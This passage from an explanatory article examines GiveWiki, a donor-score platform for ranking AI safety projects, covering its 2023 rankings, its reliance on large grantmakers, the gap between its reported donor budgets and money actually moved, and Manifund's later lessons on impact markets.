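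She also thought the sums were too small to change anyone's research plans. Prospective donors had reported a combined budget of $391,000, and she guessed that about 10% of it would be donated, or less than $1,000 for each of some 50 projects. She thought founders would barely spend five minutes on a listing for that amount, and they weren't designing feedback surveys or asking speakers for permission to share recordings. If the platform grew, she expected them to make easy changes like these and otherwise carry on as before.

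The researcher was unconvinced, arguing that if current evaluations are poor, doing more of them is not obviously an improvement, and that the system should be compared with another that costs about the same rather than with no system at all. The researcher also did not believe that cheap changes could make the most important projects easy to judge, because those projects try to go far beyond what people currently understand.

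The third round included one such project, QACI, in which a group called Orthogonal is trying to specify a goal for AI in formal mathematics. The evaluator found the main write-up very hard to read and thought the idea very unlikely to work but highly impactful if it did. QACI received 158 credits, less than a tenth of FAR AI's total. If "very unlikely" means one chance in a hundred, the idea is worth ten times as much as if it means one in a thousand, and the evaluator could not have learned from anything that happened in 2023 which was closer. The researcher's point therefore holds for technical research. CEEALAR's third place is some evidence against the charge that evaluators reward only what is easy to show, though they knew CEEALAR well.

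Drescher had two better arguments than her comparison with other funders. First, a researcher could build up a record with projects that donors understood and later use it to raise money for something nobody understood yet. Second, she didn't want to steer researchers, because she assumed that experienced people in AI safety knew better than the platform what to work on and mostly needed money to do it. But a system that ranks projects influences which ones get money, even if its operators don't intend it to.

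The two agreed on more than their long comments suggest. Drescher was, if anything, more pessimistic about measuring impact. She thought expected value might be undefined even in principle, though she was more confident that time would help. Both thought more funding would be valuable. The researcher was also much less worried about campaigns for a pause in AI development, whose effects are messy but fairly well understood. One of the platform's biggest donors was using it to look for projects of that kind.

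They also agreed that little was at stake while the platform stayed small. The researcher would have been surprised if it did more harm than good at that size. Drescher thought mistakes at a larger scale could be corrected, because whoever set the standards could add new ones for neglected kinds of work. The researcher replied that the most valuable work might be something nobody was doing and nobody would recognize even after it was finished.

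## The recommendations, the money and the years since, November 2023 to 2026

The platform listed far more projects than the 21 that evaluators rated in the third round. The talk *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, which Drescher posted at the start of October 2023, mentions 46. Drescher counted 106 in November and wrote of 88 in December. The November figure covers projects that visitors could see and send money to, while the December figure covers projects with at least one donation recorded on the platform, so the lower number doesn't mean that projects had left. If the November listings were still up in December, at least 18 of them had no recorded donor.

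According to Drescher, the team tried to find and contact every notable AI safety project. It also created some of the 106 listings itself, though she didn't say how many.

Not every listed project worked on AI. Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, was among the best-supported projects in November. By then the team was advertising the platform only for AI safety, but anyone could still use it.

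### The November and December rankings

The public recommendations were based on the support score, which measured how strongly donors backed a project and gave more weight to donors with good records. In November, 18 of the recommended projects scored above 200. So many were tied that Drescher sorted them into tiers.

| Group | Support score | Projects |
|---|---:|---|
| Tier 1 | 213 | FAR AI, Simon Institute for Longterm Governance |
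| Tier 2 | 212 | Alignment Research Center, AI Safety Support, Rational Animations, Ought, AI Impacts |
| Tier 3 | above 200 | Center for AI Safety, Alignment Jam |
| Others | above 200 | Pour Demain, Center for Reducing Suffering, Center on Long-Term Risk, Future of Humanity Institute, CEEALAR, Faunalytics, Rethink Priorities, Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Legal Priorities Project |

Drescher warned that such small differences were probably uninformative, and that new data or a small change to the algorithm could easily change the order. A month later she named a top three. FAR AI and the Simon Institute, a Geneva group that works on international cooperation against global catastrophes, kept their places. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make future AI systems act in line with human interests, came third. It had been tied with four other projects in November,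 so by Drescher's standard its third place was probably uninformative.

In December, 22 projects had scores between 186 and 213, and Drescher told readers that the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. Large gaps between the top projects would have made her suspicious, she argued, because AI safety is so uncertain. That is a good reason to distrust large gaps, but small ones can be inaccurate too. The formula, which she didn't publish in full, may have given very different projects similar scores. Lower in the ranking, the rule against dominant donors removed much of the support, and 55 of the 88 projects had scores that rounded to zero.

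Half of the 18 projects in the November tiers, including ARC, don't appear in the third round's credit table. The design allowed this because an early gift to FAR AI raised a donor's score, which increased the support for every other project the donor had backed. ARC could therefore reach the top three without any evaluator looking at its work that autumn.

The method assumes that donors who are good at choosing one kind of project are good at choosing others. This is a big assumption because the third round covered only projects with fairly small budgets, and a donor who is good at choosing podcasts may be a poor judge of research institutes.

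ARC's listing was for its theory project, but some of the donations behind the score dated from before ARC separated its theoretical research from its work on evaluating AI models. Readers couldn't tell from the score how much of the donors' confidence was in the theory work, so Drescher advised them to treat the recommendation as one for ARC as a whole.

AI Safety Events came second in credits but stayed out of the recommendations because it lacked donation data. With so few donors on record, its credits could do little to raise anyone's donor score. Drescher asked its past supporters to register their gifts and told them they might influence where "a good chunk" of the money that other donors were looking to give would go.

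Evaluators ranked the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute last of 21, yet its support score was above 200. The two results are compatible because the ranking was based on its recent work and the score on the standing of its past donors. But a visitor who looked only at the recommendations would not have known that evaluators had ranked it last.

### The funders behind the scores

By December the platform had donation records for 220 donors, only 36 of whom had entered their own records or sent them to Drescher. Most of the other records came from public sources, including a large donation database kept by Vipul Naik and the published grants of Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and what Drescher called "a certain defunct entity".

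She was more open when a reader asked about the top donors. The first three in the complete ranking were Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy programmer who helped build Skype; Open Philanthropy; and the Future Fund, which had collapsed with FTX in 2022. The platform was meant to help people find donors to follow, but the Future Fund would never make another grant. Few visitors are likely to have known these rankings, because donors could choose whether to appear in the public list, and only 22 of the 92 with positive scores did.

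Drescher had weighted donors by rank to try to keep rich donors from dominating. If rank alone had mattered, the top three would have had weights of 92, 91 and 90 out of a total of 4,278, or about 6% together. But larger and earlier gifts also counted for more, and the top donors had made many large, early grants. By Drescher's account, fund grants heavily influenced all three of her December picks, which basically showed what was popular with grantmakers in effective altruism.

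The December top three mostly showed donors what large foundations had already chosen, which was far from what she had set out to do. *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* describes donors who work in AI safety, or who merely share a flat with a researcher, and who pick up useful knowledge without trying. Some of them can spend a thousand times as many hours as an ordinary donor on questions that bear on where to give. She wanted to let people with demanding jobs in other fields draw on that knowledge, and to reach the small projects that large foundations can't afford to vet.

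A newcomer could still benefit from the list, since it condensed several sources of grant data into one page. Drescher wrote that public data favored fund grants and well-known organizations, and that readers who trusted particular experts should look up those experts' donations or invite them to join.

For readers who wanted something less orthodox, she suggested Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. All three had support scores of 209, three or four points below the leaders, and professional grantmakers accounted for less than half of that support or none of it. In her breakdown for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the influence on the score, Tallinn for 10%, and seven other donors together for the remaining 61%.

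Drescher had once worked for the organization that became the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to her later forum profile. She didn't disclose this in her December post. The score came from donors' records, so the connection didn't necessarily affect it, but she chose which high-scoring projects to single out.

Donors also couldn't use the platform to find where another dollar was needed most. Several large grants would raise a project's support score even if they left it with all the money it could use. Drescher asked readers to check that a project was raising money before they gave. For the following year, she planned to rank only projects that entered a fundraising goal and kept it up to date.

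### Budgets, a promise and donations

The imported grants were evidence of donors' past choices. Donors had made them for their own reasons, so none of that money counts as moved by the platform. The sums in the platform's announcements were what interested donors said they expected to give to charity in a year.

| Announcement in 2023 | Reported donation budgets | Donors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 17 May | about $200,000 | not stated |
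| 1 October | $391,000 | 38 |
| 28 October | $614,401 | about 50 |
| 11 November | $700,000 | not stated |
| 7 December | over $700,000 | over 50 |

According to *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023), the team arrived at the first figure, $200,000, by asking many donors whether they would consider using the platform to find projects and how much they planned to give in 2023. The donors could still give to anything else, so the money was "far from committed". The subtitle of Impact Markets' Substack version called these budgets "general, non-binding expressions of interest".

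Donors later reported their budgets on a form that took less than a minute. The team published only the total, mainly to attract project scouts, the donors whose records were used to make the recommendations. In its headlines, the team offered scouts the chance to move "up to $250,000" in May and "up to $600,000" in October. According to the October announcement, they could probably move less than 10% of the total, which would be at most about $61,000.

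If 10% of the $391,000, Drescher's earlier guess, had been split evenly among about 50 projects, each would have received $782. She expected an uneven split, in which the top projects could perhaps hope for $10,000 or more and the bottom ones for nothing. If three projects had received $10,000 each, the other 47 would have been left with an average of less than $200.

The larger budgets of November didn't improve these odds. Ten percent of $700,000 is $70,000, or about $660 for each of the 106 projects then raising money. Drescher hoped eventually to give founders a stronger incentive by attracting more than 100 donors with a combined budget of over $1 million. At the same rate and with the same number of projects, $1 million would still have provided less than $1,000 each.

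Even money that followed the recommendations wouldn't necessarily have been new money for AI safety, because the donors had reported budgets they already planned to spend. The platform could have helped by leading them to better projects than they would have chosen anyway, but nobody measured whether it did.

The announcements contained only one firm promise of money. In May, Greg Colbourn, founder of the residence CEEALAR, committed $50,000 to projects working toward a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most things people can do. Drescher and Colbourn wrote that Colbourn was already in touch with some early-stage efforts but that the cause needed more people. In *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work*, Colbourn offered free accommodation, food and a stipend to people who would organize protests, draft policy or raise funds for such work. He had made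 the subject one of his top priorities after the release of GPT-4.

It is unclear what happened to the $50,000. In the autumn Drescher said that a donor named Greg, evidently Colbourn, was one of the platform's biggest and was using it to look for projects that campaigned for a pause. She added that the platform so far seemed to have fostered activism whose effects were hard to measure. This suggests that some money had reached campaigners, but she named no recipients or amounts, and there seems to be no later public account of what Colbourn paid.

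The announcements from May to December 2023 include no total for the gifts whose donors named the platform's ranking as their recommender, and none seems to have been published since. Such a total would have been a fair first estimate of the money moved, although it would have relied on donors' own accounts of what had persuaded them. Under the Substack copy of *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, a reader wrote that they would be fascinated to hear about some of the projects funded so far, but the comment has no reply.

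### After the 2023 giving season

The December recommendations were the last Drescher posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Her next post there came 20 months later, in August 2025, and she went on to write about childhood trauma and tyranny, donations to Gaza, rights for AI systems and the welfare of wild animals. She announced neither the planned fundraising goals nor a ranking for the 2024 giving season there.

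For a while in 2026, Drescher's profile described a chatbot she was helping to develop for people who can't get or afford enough therapy. In a later version, she was looking for grantmaking jobs and wrote that she had "previously" launched a crowdsourced charity evaluator for opportunities under $100,000, evidently GiveWiki. She still listed retroactive funding among the ways she would like to work. The profile suggests that she had moved on, but there is no known closing notice, so it is unclear whether, when or why the platform closed.

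AI Safety Support, one of the projects the platform had recommended, closed. It had been in the second tier in November and fourth in credits. A commenter on *Shutting down AI Safety Support* believed that lack of funding was the only reason, and added that unpaid people tend to quit and move on, which makes it hard to start again. The problems may well have begun before the November ranking, because an evaluator's remark that autumn implies that nobody was maintaining the group's page of links any more. The support score couldn't reflect such problems because it was based on past donations, which stay on record whatever happens to the recipients.

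Manifund, the funding platform behind the later proposal for tradable stakes in charities, also struggled to interest people in impact markets. In a 2026 retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, one of its founders writes that nobody signed up for a session he proposed on their future, at a conference whose speakers included Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander, both early supporters of the idea. Manifund had planned to prove the value of impact markets with small trials, but he concluded that the markets aren't worth the complication at small scales. People with the judgment of a good angel investor are scarce and hard to coordinate.

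An empty conference session is weak evidence, but the verdict on small trials deserves more weight because it comes from someone who had built such a market and still thinks it is the best known way to coordinate philanthropy at scale. He doesn't mention GiveWiki, whose scores were simpler than Manifund's tradable stakes, so his account can't explain why Drescher's platform went quiet. One reader objected that people have little incentive to do good work in the hope of a later reward if they aren't certain it will come. That objection does apply to GiveWiki, whose donors were waiting for prizes that no funder had promised.

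Manifund had more success with regranting, in which a funder gives trusted people a budget to pass on to projects. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), another Manifund post, puts the program's total budget to date at $5.2 million. Drescher also called her project scouts regrantors, but they had only their own money to give and hoped that others would copy them. Some funders were evidently willing to pay for the judgment of well-connected people, at least when they could choose those people themselves.

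According to the same post, people who make excellent early donations gain too little influence from them, which is the problem donor scores were meant to solve. Manifund's own attempt at a leaderboard, in *Impact markets made concrete*, covers only five organizations and uses a different formula, in which each funder's record depends on how much money the organizations raised later. The top places went to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom had been in GiveWiki's top three.

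Manifund, too, found it surprisingly hard to get complete donation data. It used Naik's database and had to gather much of the rest from scattered websites. Smaller donors also did well on its leaderboard, including Eric Rogstad, who had made one of the earliest donations to the relaunch of LessWrong, the project that became Lightcone.
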